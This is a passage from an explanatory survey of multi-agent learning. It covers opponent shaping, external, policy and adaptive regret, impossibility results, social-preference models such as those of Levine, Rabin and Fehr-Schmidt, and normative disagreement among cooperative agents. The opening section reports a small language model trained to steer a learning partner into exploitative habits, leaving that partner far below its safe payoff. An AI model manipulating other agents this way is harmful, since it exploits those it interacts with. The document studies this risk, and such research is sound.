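| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the stag hunt, both players do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer. Ordinary learners settled on hares in 90 per cent of runs, while the shaper always led its partner to the stag. Garcia Segura and colleagues also changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff. The shaper then led its partner to cooperate in every run. The same technique can therefore help or exploit a partner, depending on the shaper's payoffs.

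The results were similar when the partner began by cooperating about 75, 50 or 25 per cent of the time. Giving an ordinary learner a summary of the current game did not make it a successful shaper, so the extra information alone does not explain the results.

The prisoner's dilemma result is more extreme than extortion in the sense of Press and Dyson. Their extortioner always leaves the partner at least the payoff for mutual defection, which is why cooperating is the partner's best response. Here, the partner earned 0.10 when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. In matching pennies, the partner lost almost every round, although tossing a coin would have let it break even. The shaper had steered its partner into habits that the partner failed to unlearn, without making cooperation worthwhile. One possible reason is that a learner that almost always makes the same choice gets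 little chance to discover a better one.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that one learner is easy to exploit, but weaker evidence about learners in general. The analysis of multiplicative weights shows that some learning rules lose very little in matching pennies, even to a player who knows them exactly. Garcia Segura and colleagues also point out that they tested only one small model, using fixed one-word actions in games with two players and two actions. Models that can talk might negotiate, threaten or warn each other, and today's leading models are far more capable than Gemma 2. The risk they describe applies mainly to models that continue to train on their own interactions.

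### Beyond two players and two actions

Some evidence comes from larger games. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated economy in which, by default, five companies and three investors make decisions over 100 years. Companies can spend money on reducing climate risk, which costs them profit but benefits everyone.

*Advantage Alignment* uses an action's *advantage* instead of LOLA's imagined learning steps. The advantage is how much more the action earns than the player would expect on average. If a player's own recent actions have had positive advantages, the method adds a bonus for actions that are good for the others. If they have had negative advantages, it favours actions that are bad for the others. This resembles tit for tat, but it works with any number of players and with choices more complex than cooperating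 or defecting.

Agents trained with this method accumulated more total wealth than agents trained with standard reinforcement learning, including those given an added incentive to invest responsibly. They also spent less on reducing climate risk, which Duque and colleagues attribute to better-chosen investments. But the original simulation had almost no conflict between private and common interests, and the researchers had to make spending on climate risk 70 times as effective before a clear dilemma appeared. The result shows that shaping methods can run in a game of this size, but it is much weaker evidence of how real companies would respond.

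Shaping also depends on conditions that the small games build in. The player has to meet the same partner often enough to make up for the payoff it loses while teaching, and the partner has to notice what the player does. With many players, a partner's behaviour may depend more on everyone else's moves than on the player's. The methods above also assume that the partner's payoffs stay the same while its strategy changes, although some partners' preferences change too. A player may have to experiment to find out whether these conditions hold, and if the partner might be using grim trigger, no learning method can guarantee a good result.

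## Measuring regret when the partner responds

Some partners leave little for anyone to earn, so a low payoff doesn't show that a learning method is bad. Researchers therefore often measure the method's regret, the difference between what the player earned and what it could have earned. If the partner responds to the player, "could have earned" has more than one meaning.

### External regret

*External regret* compares the player with the best single action, supposing that the partner's moves had stayed the same. If the player chose aₜ and the partner chose bₜ in round t, external regret after T rounds is

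max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

A player has *no external regret* if this total, divided by the number of rounds, falls to zero as play continues. A method that achieves this against every partner is *universally consistent*, or Hannan consistent, after the statistician James Hannan, who studied the problem in 1957.

Multiplicative weights is one such method. With N actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, its expected external regret over T rounds is at most √(T ln N / 2). *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations* (Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok, 2024) uses this bound. With two actions, the bound is 19 points over 1,000 rounds and 186 over 100,000, or about 0.019 and 0.002 per round. (The earlier limit of 37 points in matching pennies is the same bound for payoffs with twice the range.) The bound holds even if the partner knows the method and plans against it.

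In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a player cannot cooperate often and have low external regret. Whenever it cooperates, defecting would have earned at least 1 more against the same move. Its external regret is therefore at least the number of times it has cooperated, so if its average regret per round approaches zero, the fraction of rounds in which it cooperates must also approach zero.

### Policy regret

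Arora, Dekel and Tewari proposed *policy regret* in 2012 to take the partner's reaction into account. It is

max over a of Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ)

where bₜ(a) is the move the partner would have made in round t if the player had chosen a in every round up to then. The table applies both measures to 100 rounds against tit for tat, with the usual payoffs.

| Player's strategy | Total payoff | External regret | Policy regret |
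|---|---|---|---|
| **Tit for tat** | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| **Always defect** | 104 | 0 | 196 |

The 200 in the first row is calculated as if the partner would have kept cooperating through 100 defections, but tit for tat would have cooperated during only the first.

In some settings, a player can't keep both external regret and policy regret low. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which the payoff depends on the player's last three moves. Making the same move three times in a row earns 1/2, changing after two equal moves earns 1, and any move earns 0 if the previous two differed. A player who always repeats one move earns 1/2 a round, and no strategy averages more. But in every round, given the moves so far, the other move would have earned 1, so external regret grows by 1/2 a round. The paper's theorem is that every sequence of moves with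 low regret of one kind has high regret of the other.

The example supports that claim only if one payoff is changed slightly. As it stands, a player who makes each move twice before changing earns 1 and 0 in turn, which also averages 1/2, and has no regret of either kind. If changing earns 0.9 instead of 1, the pattern averages only 0.45 and the two kinds of regret conflict.

External regret and policy regret agree when both players use suitable learning methods. A learner is *stable* if changing its partner's last few moves would hardly change its choices, as with multiplicative weights. Arora and colleagues prove that two stable learners with no external regret also have no policy regret. Their version of policy regret accounts only for the effects of changing the player's last m moves, where m is small compared with √T.

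This agreement doesn't help players cooperate. Two multiplicative-weights learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma both learn to defect, and neither has policy regret in this sense, because cooperating for a few rounds would hardly have changed what the other did.

### An impossibility theorem

Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, ask whether any learner can do well with every partner who is willing to cooperate. They give the learner a list E of strategies, such as "always choose the first action", and define *adaptive regret* as

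max over e in E of J(e, φ) − J(π, φ)

J is the average payoff per round in an endless game. In the long run, a learner with no adaptive regret does as well as if it had known from the start which listed strategy earns the most with its partner.

Unforgiving partners make this impossible. In the following game, the numbers are the player's payoffs:

| | b₁ | b₂ | b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a₁** | 2 | 0 | 1 |
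| **a₂** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Partner 1 chooses b₁ until the player first chooses a₂, then b₃ forever. Partner 2 chooses b₂ until the player first chooses a₁, then b₃ forever. A player who knew which partner it had could earn 2 a round. If the player doesn't know and chooses a₁ on its first move with probability p, it can average at most 1 + p with partner 1 and 2 − p with partner 2. The lower of these two limits is highest when p is one half, so no strategy guarantees an average above 1.5 with both partners.

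One response is to consider only partners who forgive. Loftin and Oliehoek call a partner *flexible* if each listed strategy has a single long-run average payoff and a trial of s rounds estimates that payoff with an expected error of at most c/sʳ, whatever happened before the trial. Here c and r are constants, and r is above 1/4. De Farias and Megiddo's 2003 algorithm, which tries out strategies for longer and longer periods, has no adaptive regret with flexible partners.

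Even fictitious play is not flexible. Suppose both players receive the payoffs in the table and the player has chosen a₁ for 1,000 rounds. A partner using fictitious play will keep choosing b₁ until the player has chosen a₂ more often than a₁. A 500-round trial of a₂ therefore earns nothing, although a₂ would average 2 in the long run. After 10,000 rounds of a₁, even a 5,000-round trial would earn nothing.

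Loftin and Oliehoek therefore consider a wider class. A partner is *open-ended* if committing to a listed strategy forever gives the same long-run average payoff after every possible history. This class includes every flexible partner and, when the listed strategies are fixed actions, fictitious play in all common-payoff games. With an open-ended partner, the player can eventually recover from any earlier mistake, but may not know how long that will take.

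Their theorem shows that forgiveness is not enough. For every N of 3 or more, there is a game with N actions per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 in which every learning algorithm has some open-ended partner with whom its adaptive regret is at least

½ · [(N − 2)/N − δ]²

The number δ can be arbitrarily close to zero. Without it, the bound is about 0.06 per round with three actions and 0.32 with ten, and it approaches 0.5 as N grows.

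The proof uses a coordination game in which both players earn 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. The partner begins by choosing at random, which earns the player 1/N on average. What it does next depends on the learner:

- Some learners eventually settle on one action. The partner waits until the learner has almost certainly settled. It then begins to reward one action that the learner was unlikely to settle on, by choosing that action whenever the learner chose it in the previous round. Otherwise it keeps choosing at random. The learner goes on earning 1/N and never discovers the action that would earn 1.
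- Other learners never stop switching. Each time the learner changes action, the partner chooses at random for longer than the learner is likely to persist, and only then starts to match it. Any action would earn 1 in the long run, but the learner gives up on each too early. With every switch, the partner sets its delay so that the learner is half as likely to outlast it as before.

A third kind of learner decides at random whether it will ever settle. The partner then uses whichever plan causes the learner more regret, which gives the bound in the theorem.

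Powers and colleagues excused early mistakes for grim trigger. That doesn't help here, because after exploring, a learner can still earn as much from an open-ended partner as it could have from the start.

The theorem is about the worst case, with a strange partner that has to know the learner's algorithm and uses that knowledge to withhold cooperation that could benefit both players. A different partner defeats each algorithm, and the second partner above would reward any learner that stuck to one action. For the third kind of learner, the partner's strategy may not be computable. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable learner could succeed with all computable open-ended partners.

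They suggest assuming instead that the partner adapts only when it has a reason to. For example, one could assume that it uses the simplest strategy that is a best response to its beliefs about the player. If it is certain that the player will always choose a₁, it has no reason to use grim trigger, because always choosing b₁ is simpler and earns just as much. If it thinks a₁ and a₂ are equally likely, an adaptive strategy may be worth the extra complexity. They do not offer a learning algorithm based on this assumption.

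### Partners with short memories

The partner in the theorem can keep lengthening the commitment it demands because it remembers the whole game. Arora, Dekel and Tewari showed that if the partner instead responds only to the player's last m moves, the player can repeat each action for a block of more than m rounds and treat the block as a single move.

Against tit for tat, for which m is 1, blocks of ten rounds would earn:

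| | After a block of cooperation | After a block of defection |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate for ten rounds** | 30 | 27 |
| **Defect for ten rounds** | 14 | 10 |

Cooperation now earns more in both columns, so an ordinary learner with no external regret comes to prefer it. But the player learns more slowly because it makes fewer separate choices. If it sees only the payoffs of the actions it takes, its worst-case policy regret grows at least in proportion to T^(2/3), compared with √T for external regret.

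This method depends on the partner remembering only the player's moves. A partner who also remembers its own moves can use them to store information about the distant past. Grim trigger, for example, needs only one round of memory if the partner defects whenever it defected in the previous round.

### Repeated policy regret

The benchmark above also includes only fixed actions. Against tit for two tats, constant cooperation earns 3 a round and constant defection soon earns only 1, so a constant cooperator has no policy regret. But a player who alternates between defection and cooperation averages 4.

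Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, propose a broader measure, *repeated policy regret*:

max over π̂ of J(π̂, φ) − J(π, φ)

Here J is the expected total payoff over T rounds, and φ lists the rules the partner uses in each round. The alternative π̂ can respond to the history of play and change over time. The partner's rules stay the same in the comparison, but its moves change because they respond to a different history.

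Liu and colleagues illustrate the measure with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are 1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0, which are the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0 divided by 5. Two players with no external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each per round. Two players using tit for tat earn 0.6 each per round, but each has external regret of 0.4 per round. Their repeated policy regret is only 0.4 for the whole game, however long it lasts, because the best alternative against tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect.

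The player can keep this regret low against every partner only if there are limits on both the alternative and the partner. Liu and colleagues show why with a game in which the player guesses which side of a coin the partner will show. The partner always shows the side the player is less likely to guess, so the player is right at most half the time. An alternative that can change freely from round to round could be right every time. So could one that never changes but remembers everything, because it could count the rounds and use a different guess for each. The alternative must therefore change slowly and have limited recall.

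The partner must also have limited recall. In a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, Liu and colleagues give the partner two extra actions for the opening round. One commits it to copying the player's first move in round two, and the other to doing the opposite. From round three on, the partner repeats its own last move, so it never needs to look back more than one round. Knowing the player's strategy, it picks the opening that makes it at least as likely to defect forever as to cooperate forever. The player then averages at most 2.5 from round two on, but could have averaged at least 3 with the right first move.

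Liu and colleagues therefore require the partner's memory to fade. If two histories share their last L rounds, the partner's probability of taking any given action may differ between them by at most a factor of 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. Tit for tat breaks this rule because it cooperates with probability 1 after one history and 0 after another. The paper's learning guarantees therefore do not cover tit for tat, the strategy that motivates the measure.

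One of those guarantees concerns a simpler form of the regret, in which the player considers changing its strategy in one round at a time. For two players, the guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8, which limits it to partners who barely respond to the history of play. For example, a partner who cooperates half the time after one history may cooperate at most about 56 per cent of the time after any other.

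Another guarantee covers much more responsive partners, as long as they change their rules slowly. Every player must have a bounded memory and always give each action some minimum probability. A version of tit for tat that makes the wrong move 10 per cent of the time qualifies. The number of rounds needed to bring average regret below ε is roughly proportional to V/ε⁴, where V is the total amount by which the partner's rules and the alternative change. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many rounds if V stays the same. If the partner keeps changing at a steady rate, V grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the guarantee never takes effect.

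### Populations that already cooperate

Loftin and colleagues make an assumption about where the partner comes from. It belongs to a population whose members play a repeated game with one another, each with private payoffs, and the population has two properties:

- *Consistency*: each member has low external regret with any partner.
- *Compatibility*: any two members do about as well as in some *Pareto-optimal equilibrium* of the one-shot game, meaning a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

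A newcomer aims to be as good a partner as the members are. Its *altruistic regret* is the payoff its partner would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner, minus the payoff the partner actually gets, summed over the game. For example, if two players get 2 each when both choose A, 1 each when both choose B, and nothing otherwise, a newcomer who settles on B with its partner has an altruistic regret of 1 per round.

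The standard is low in the prisoner's dilemma. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-shot game, so a population of constant defectors is consistent and compatible. A newcomer who always defects therefore has no altruistic regret.

Neither consistency nor compatibility is enough alone. Consistent members may settle on poor outcomes, and a newcomer may then be unable to learn how to do better even from unlimited records of their games. Compatible members who are not consistent may punish one wrong move forever, so a newcomer has to imitate them perfectly.

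Imitation can take a lot of data. If members recognise each other by their first k moves, as copies of Powers and colleagues' algorithm do, the number of openings a newcomer must have seen grows as N²ᵏ, which is the number of possible openings with N actions.

A population with both properties can still turn a newcomer away. If the newcomer has seen M of the possible openings, its chance of failing to be recognised can be as high as

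(1 − 1/Nᵏ) · (1 − M/N²ᵏ)

With two actions and five opening moves, there are 1,024 openings, and a newcomer who has seen half of them fails 48 per cent of the time. In the worst case, the partner then gets nothing for the rest of the game.

Consistency does help the newcomer after the opening. Loftin and colleagues propose a strategy called *imitate-then-commit*, in which the newcomer first imitates a member for a set number of rounds. It then commits to a strategy against which the partner, by best responding, would earn at least as much as it did during the opening. A consistent partner must come close to a best response, or its external regret would grow. Low external regret is a poor goal for a player whose partner responds, but a partner with low external regret is easier to predict.

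With this strategy, the data needed grow exponentially with the length of the imitation phase, not the whole game. This saves an enormous amount of data in a long game, but the requirement can still be large. With two actions, two possible sets of private payoffs and five rounds of imitation, the bound requires about 36 million recorded games to ensure that imitated openings match real ones at least 90 per cent of the time, though fewer may be enough in practice. The guarantee also assumes that members reach good payoffs with one another within the imitation phase, which would be hard in five rounds.

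### Games with changing states

In a stochastic game, also called a Markov game, a player has far more strategies to try. Nguyen-Tang and Arora (2024), in *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, study a learner with A actions who plays T episodes of H steps each in a game with S states. The partner chooses its policy for each episode in response to the learner's policies in that episode and earlier ones. The table gives the policy regret bounds they prove for different partners, omitting constant factors.

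| Partner | Policy regret |
|---|---|
| Remembers every episode | At least T in the worst case |
| Remembers a few episodes but may change how it responds | At least √(T(SA)^H) in the worst case |
| Remembers a few episodes and always responds by the same rule | At least T or A^(HS), whichever is smaller, in the worst case |
| The same, and responds alike to similar policies | At most √T times a factor that depends on the game |

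The third row shows that a short memory is no longer enough. With ten states, two actions and five steps, the learner has 2⁵⁰ deterministic policies, about a quadrillion. If the partner's response to one policy gives no information about its response to another, the learner may have to try them all.

In the last row, if two of the learner's policies agree at a given state and step, the partner must respond to both in the same way there. If the partner considers only the current episode, the learner has to learn just 100 responses, one for each combination of state, step and action. Nguyen-Tang and Arora call such partners "consistent", a word Loftin and colleagues use in a different sense, and argue that the condition is natural for a self-interested partner.

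That argument is doubtful because a partner's best move now often depends on what the learner will do in later states. A partner who plans ahead would therefore violate the condition, and a firm that answers a price cut in one market by cutting its own prices in another would too.

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) relaxes the condition for games in which players see only part of the state. The partner's response may depend on the learner's whole policy, as long as small changes in that policy cause only small changes in the response. The learner keeps the same policy for a stretch of episodes, and the maximum length of a stretch doubles each time. A stretch ends early if the partner's behaviour contradicts the learner's current model. Policy regret again grows roughly with √T, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on that rate in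 general.

The method also works if the partner never completely forgets, as long as the influence of earlier episodes shrinks by a constant factor each time. It doesn't cover a partner who ignores small departures from an agreement but retaliates fully once they pass a fixed threshold.

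## Goals that depend on the partner

Every measure of regret described so far uses fixed payoffs for the player, so an outcome is worth the same whoever the partner is. But how much people value an outcome often depends on the partner. Someone may gladly split a bill with a generous friend and resent the same split with a person who never pays. To model this, economists treat the numbers in the game table as *material payoffs*, usually money. They then calculate the player's *utility*, which is how much the player actually values an outcome, from those payoffs and something about the partner.

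### Caring about the partner's character

Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, gives each player i a coefficient aᵢ between −1 and 1. It is positive for an altruistic player, zero for a selfish one and negative for a spiteful one. With one partner j, player i's utility is

uᵢ + [(aᵢ + λaⱼ)/(1 + λ)] · uⱼ

where uᵢ and uⱼ are the material payoffs. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's own coefficient counts. If λ is 0, the player gives every partner's payoff the same weight.

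In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, let b be the weight on the partner's payoff. If the partner cooperates, cooperating is worth 3 + 3b and defecting 5, so cooperating is better when b is above 2/3. If the partner defects, cooperating is worth 5b and defecting 1 + b, so cooperating is better when b is above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant above 2/3 and defection below 1/4. The table shows a player with a coefficient of 0.8 when λ is 1:

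| Partner's coefficient | Weight b | If the partner cooperates | If the partner defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.8** | 0.8 | Cooperate 5.4, defect 5 | Cooperate 4, defect 1.8 |
| **−0.6** | 0.1 | Cooperate 3.3, defect 5 | Cooperate 0.5, defect 1.1 |

Cooperation is dominant with the first partner, and defection is dominant with the second. The player therefore needs to know what kind of person the partner is, but doesn't need to predict the partner's move. With fixed selfish payoffs, a player in this game could ignore the partner altogether.

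If the player can't tell which kind of partner it has, the choice depends on the share of altruists in the population. Suppose every partner has one of these two coefficients, and the player expects altruists to cooperate and the others to defect. Cooperating gains 0.4 with an altruist and loses 0.6 with anyone else, so it is worthwhile only if at least 60 per cent of partners are altruists.

### Testing the formula in the laboratory

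Levine fitted the formula to ultimatum games over $10, in which the proposer demanded an amount to keep. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount, so a selfish proposer would demand at least $9.95. Levine pooled the final round of experiments in four countries and grouped the 130 demands:

| Demand | Share of demands | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **About $5** | 28% | 100% |
| **About $6** | 52% | 82% |
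| **About $7 or more** | 20% | 65% |

A fixed degree of spite can't explain both columns. Levine assumed three types of people, each making one of the three demands. The acceptance rates imply that the middle type is indifferent between accepting $3 when the proposer keeps $7 and rejecting the offer. If λ is 0, this type must put a weight of −3/7 on the other player's money. But after accounting for rejections, a proposer with that weight would value a $7 demand at 3.71 and a $6 demand at 3.43, and so would not make the $6 demand that this type made.

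The formula fits if λ is positive, because a large demand then suggests that the proposer is spiteful, so even a fairly tolerant responder may reject it. Levine chose a λ of 0.45, with coefficients of −0.9 for 20 per cent of people and −0.22 for 52 per cent. The remaining 28 per cent were altruists, but these data couldn't show how altruistic they were.

Levine used the *centipede game*, in which two players take turns either taking 80 per cent of a pot of money or passing, which doubles the pot. At the last move, a player can take $3.20 and leave the partner $0.80, or pass and get $1.60 while the partner gets $6.40. In the experiment, 18 per cent of those who reached this move passed. Levine used these passes to set the altruists' coefficient at 0.29, then predicted the earlier moves without adjusting anything else. By his measure, players' choices fell short of the best choice by about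 1.5 cents a game under his model and 14.5 cents under a model with selfish players.

A third experiment let people contribute tokens to a common pool that benefited the whole group. Levine's figures imply that nobody should contribute in two of the four versions and that the altruists, 28 per cent of people, should give everything in the other two. Total contributions were 0 and 7 per cent of the maximum in the first pair and 29 and 24 per cent in the second. These totals are close to the predictions, but most contributors gave only some of their tokens, which the formula rules out. The groups also stayed together from round to round, so some people may have contributed to encourage others to do the same.

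The centipede result is the best evidence for the formula, because it uses figures from a different game. The fitted population is harder to believe. In it, 72 per cent of people have a negative coefficient, and a person of the middle type would pay up to about 22 cents to make an average stranger lose a dollar.

### Caring about the partner's intentions

A player may instead respond to what the partner is trying to do in the present game, whatever the partner is like in general. Rabin (1993), in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*, defines player i's *kindness* to j as

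kᵢ = (what i expects j to get − j's equitable payoff) / (the most i could give j − the least i could give j)

The equitable payoff is halfway between j's highest and lowest payoffs among the efficient outcomes open to i, meaning those that i can't improve for one player without making the other worse off. If i can't affect j's payoff, kᵢ is 0. Player i's utility is then

uᵢ + kⱼ · (1 + kᵢ)

where kⱼ is how kind i believes j is being. When kⱼ is positive, i gains by being kind in return, and when it is negative, i gains by being unkind.

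Suppose both players in the prisoner's dilemma expect cooperation. Each can give the other 3 or 0, so the equitable payoff is 1.5, and cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting −1/2. Cooperating is worth 3.75 (3 in material payoff plus 0.75 from kindness) and defecting is worth 5.25 (5 plus 0.25), so both players would defect. If all the material payoffs were one-fifth as large, cooperating would be worth 1.35 and defecting 1.25, so both would cooperate. Kindness has upper and lower limits, so material payoffs matter more as the stakes rise.

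Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in Rabin's sense when the stakes are at most a quarter of their usual size. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, because each player sees the other as unkind. A fixed weight on the partner's payoff can't produce both equilibria, because a player needs a weight of at least 2/3 to cooperate with a cooperator, and with that weight would also cooperate with a defector.

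The kindness of a partner's action also depends on what else the partner could have done. If the rules force the partner to cooperate, its kindness is 0 and the player defects. Rabin cites psychological experiments in which people judged others partly by their motives, though less strictly than his model implies. He also cites a review of one-shot experiments on public goods, where people typically gave 40 to 60 per cent of the amount that would have been best for the group. He interprets this research as showing that people's willingness to give depends heavily on whether they think others are doing their share.

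### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Rabin's utilities can't go into an ordinary payoff table because they depend on beliefs as well as actions. In the Battle of the Sexes with slightly lower stakes than before, if the woman goes to her preferred film, the man's best response depends on what he thinks she believes. If he thinks she expects him there, he wants to join her. If he thinks she expects him at his own preferred film, he concludes that she is giving up her own payoff to hurt him, and he prefers to stay away.

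Games in which utility depends directly on beliefs are called *psychological games*. *Psychological Games and Sequential Rationality* (Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1989) introduced the framework that Rabin used. Levine's formula doesn't need that framework, because each player's coefficient is ordinary private information that the partner can try to infer.

In *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) give the example of a traveller tipping a taxi driver she will never meet again. She loses θ units of utility for every dollar the tip falls short of what the driver expects. If θ is above 1, she tips exactly what she thinks the driver expects, so she may give one driver $5 and another $8 for the same service.

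They also describe a game in which a player 2 who cares enough about reciprocity wants to do the opposite of whatever player 1 expects, so no fixed plan can work if player 1 expects it. Player 1 can stop, which leaves player 2 with 5, or let player 2 choose between two splits. Player 2 can then take 9 and leave 1, or take 1 and leave 9. If player 1 expected player 2 to take the 9, letting player 2 choose was kind, and player 2 wants to give the 9 away. If player 1 expected to receive the 9, the same move was selfish, and player 2 wants to keep the 9.

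### The rival explanation from equal outcomes

People may behave this way without caring about the partner's character or intentions. In a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, a player simply dislikes unequal outcomes, a preference called *inequity aversion*. Its utility is

uᵢ − α · max(uⱼ − uᵢ, 0) − β · max(uᵢ − uⱼ, 0)

where α measures the dislike of being behind and β the dislike of being ahead.

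In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator is worth 5 − 5β, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5α and defecting is worth 1. A player with a β above 0.4 therefore responds to cooperation by cooperating and to defection by defecting, as Rabin's player does when the stakes are low. Under the same formula, an α above 3/4 is enough to make someone reject $3 out of $10 in the ultimatum game.

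Experiments can distinguish between the explanations by keeping the outcomes the same and changing how much choice the partner had. If the rules force the partner to cooperate, a player with a β above 0.4 still cooperates, but Rabin's player defects. Levine's player learns nothing from a forced move and relies on its prior opinion of the partner. The psychological evidence that Rabin cites supports some role for intentions. *Direct Tests of Models of Social Preferences and Introduction of a New Model* (2005) reports experiments designed to test inequity aversion and a related model, and uses the results to propose a different model, egocentric altruism. Neither source rules out a concern for equality alongside other motives.

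### When to work alone

A partner can also affect which goal is worth pursuing even when the player doesn't care about the partner's payoff, because some goals require two players. Work on ad hoc teamwork usually assumes that all teammates have the same goal. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026) drop that assumption in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*. They compare cooperation to sharing a journey with a friend, which makes sense only if both are going the same way.

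In this setting, a goal is worth pursuing if it rewards the agent and either the agent can achieve it alone or a teammate shares it. Joint goals always give a higher reward than solo ones. An agent should therefore work alone when no teammate shares any of its goals, and look for a shared goal otherwise.

One of the two tasks is a grid with four corners and a centre. Two agents must reach the same corner to get any reward there, and each corner gives 1 or 0 depending on the agent. The centre gives 0.2 to an agent who goes there alone. Agents can't move again once they arrive, so a corner worth 1 to an agent is a better choice than the centre only if the partner is more than 20 per cent likely to go there too. The other task is a version of level-based foraging with apples, oranges and plums, in which each agent wants only some kinds of fruit. In both tasks, the agent sees a slightly noisy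 signal of its teammate's goals.

Their method, GRILL, separates choosing a goal from carrying it out:

1. A network studies recordings of other agents, sorts stretches of behaviour into goals without being told what the goals were, and learns to imitate the actions that belong to each.
2. A second network learns by trial and error which of these goals to pursue in a given situation.

The split exists because everyone picks an apple the same way, but whether to go for it depends on both agents' goals.

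GRILL had higher average scores than three other methods in both tasks, whether the agents' goals overlapped fully, partly or not at all. On the grid, all the methods did about equally well when goals overlapped. When they didn't, all did much worse, because agents kept going to corners where nobody would join them. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, chose the right square less than 30 per cent of the time. In foraging, GRILL scored much higher than the other methods, and over 90 per cent of the goals it pursued were worth pursuing. But when the teammate shared its goals, GRILL worked alone too often, and slightly more often than the other methods did.

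Part of GRILL's lead in foraging may have little to do with judging when to cooperate. All the methods had the same total experience, but only GRILL learned from recordings of other agents. The other methods often tried to collect fruit that was worth nothing to them, which is a mistake with any teammate.

A version of GRILL that also learned to predict the teammate's actions scored only 5.5 per cent higher in foraging when the signal of the teammate's goals was fairly clear. Its advantage grew to 95 per cent with a very noisy signal and 143 per cent with no signal. Modelling the partner is therefore most useful when its goals are unclear. Each experiment had only two agents, and both could see the whole grid.

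### Disagreement between fair-minded agents

Rabin assumes that both players share one idea of what is fair. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, show how cooperation can fail when they don't. They use this version of the Battle of the Sexes, with concerts by Bach and Stravinsky:

| | Partner chooses Bach | Partner chooses Stravinsky |
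|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Three impartial standards lead to three different choices. Maximising the total payoff favours Bach, with 5 against 4 for Stravinsky. Maximising the lower of the two payoffs favours Stravinsky, where it is 2 instead of 1. Maximising the product of the two expected payoffs favours choosing the concert by a coin toss that both players can see, which gives 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. If one agent maximises the total and the other maximises the lower payoff, they go to different concerts and earn nothing, although each is trying to be fair to both.

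This differs from a clash of conventions between players with the same goal, because each concert favours a different player and can be defended on principle. If the payoffs were 3 and 2 for Bach and 2 and 3 for Stravinsky, the shared coin toss would be acceptable under every impartial standard. Some demands are unreasonable under any of these standards. For example, nobody could defend payoffs of 1 and 11 as fairer than 15 and 10, which have a higher total, a smaller gap and a better result for the worse-off player.

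Agreeing on a standard may still not be enough, because maximising the total and protecting the worse-off player both require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. If we doubled the partner's payoffs in the table, the two concerts would tie under both standards.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately with two methods and then paired them. The first method was LOLA, the opponent-shaping method described earlier. The second extended tit for tat to larger games by learning a cooperative strategy that maximises a chosen standard and punishing a partner who departs from that strategy. The paired agents usually cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma and in a similar game on a grid. In games like the one above, they did slightly worse if they had the same standard and much worse if they had different ones.

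In a more complex game, agents collected coins on a grid. Some coins required both agents and benefited one more than the other, while a single agent could take other coins for itself. Agents that aimed for equal payoffs sometimes took a coin to even them out, and agents that maximised the total payoff could mistake this for cheating and punish it.

Two agents with different standards scored 0.12, where 1 is the best possible result under one of the two standards. When the agents swapped seats, they scored 0.92, possibly because each then held the standard that favoured its partner, so neither asked for more than the other was willing to give.

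### Accepting more than one standard

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues propose making agents *norm-adaptive*. Such an agent has a list of acceptable standards and starts with one of them. If the partner seems to be following another standard on the list, the agent picks again from the list. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of the standards on its list. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the agents' lists had nothing in common. In the coin game, the score of 0.12 rose to 0.69 when one agent accepted both standards and to 0.91 when the other did.

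But a flexible agent can be exploited. If it accepts both standards and its partner accepts only one, they end up following the partner's. Suppose each agent in the concert game can either insist on the standard that favours it or accept both, and that two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time. Leaving out any rounds lost before they agree, the average payoffs are:

| | Partner accepts both | Partner insists |
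|---|---|---|
| **Accept both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Insist** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This has the same structure as Chicken. An agent does best to insist if its partner is flexible, and to be flexible if its partner insists. Norm-adaptive agents can avoid a breakdown, but their designers still have a reason to make them stubborn.

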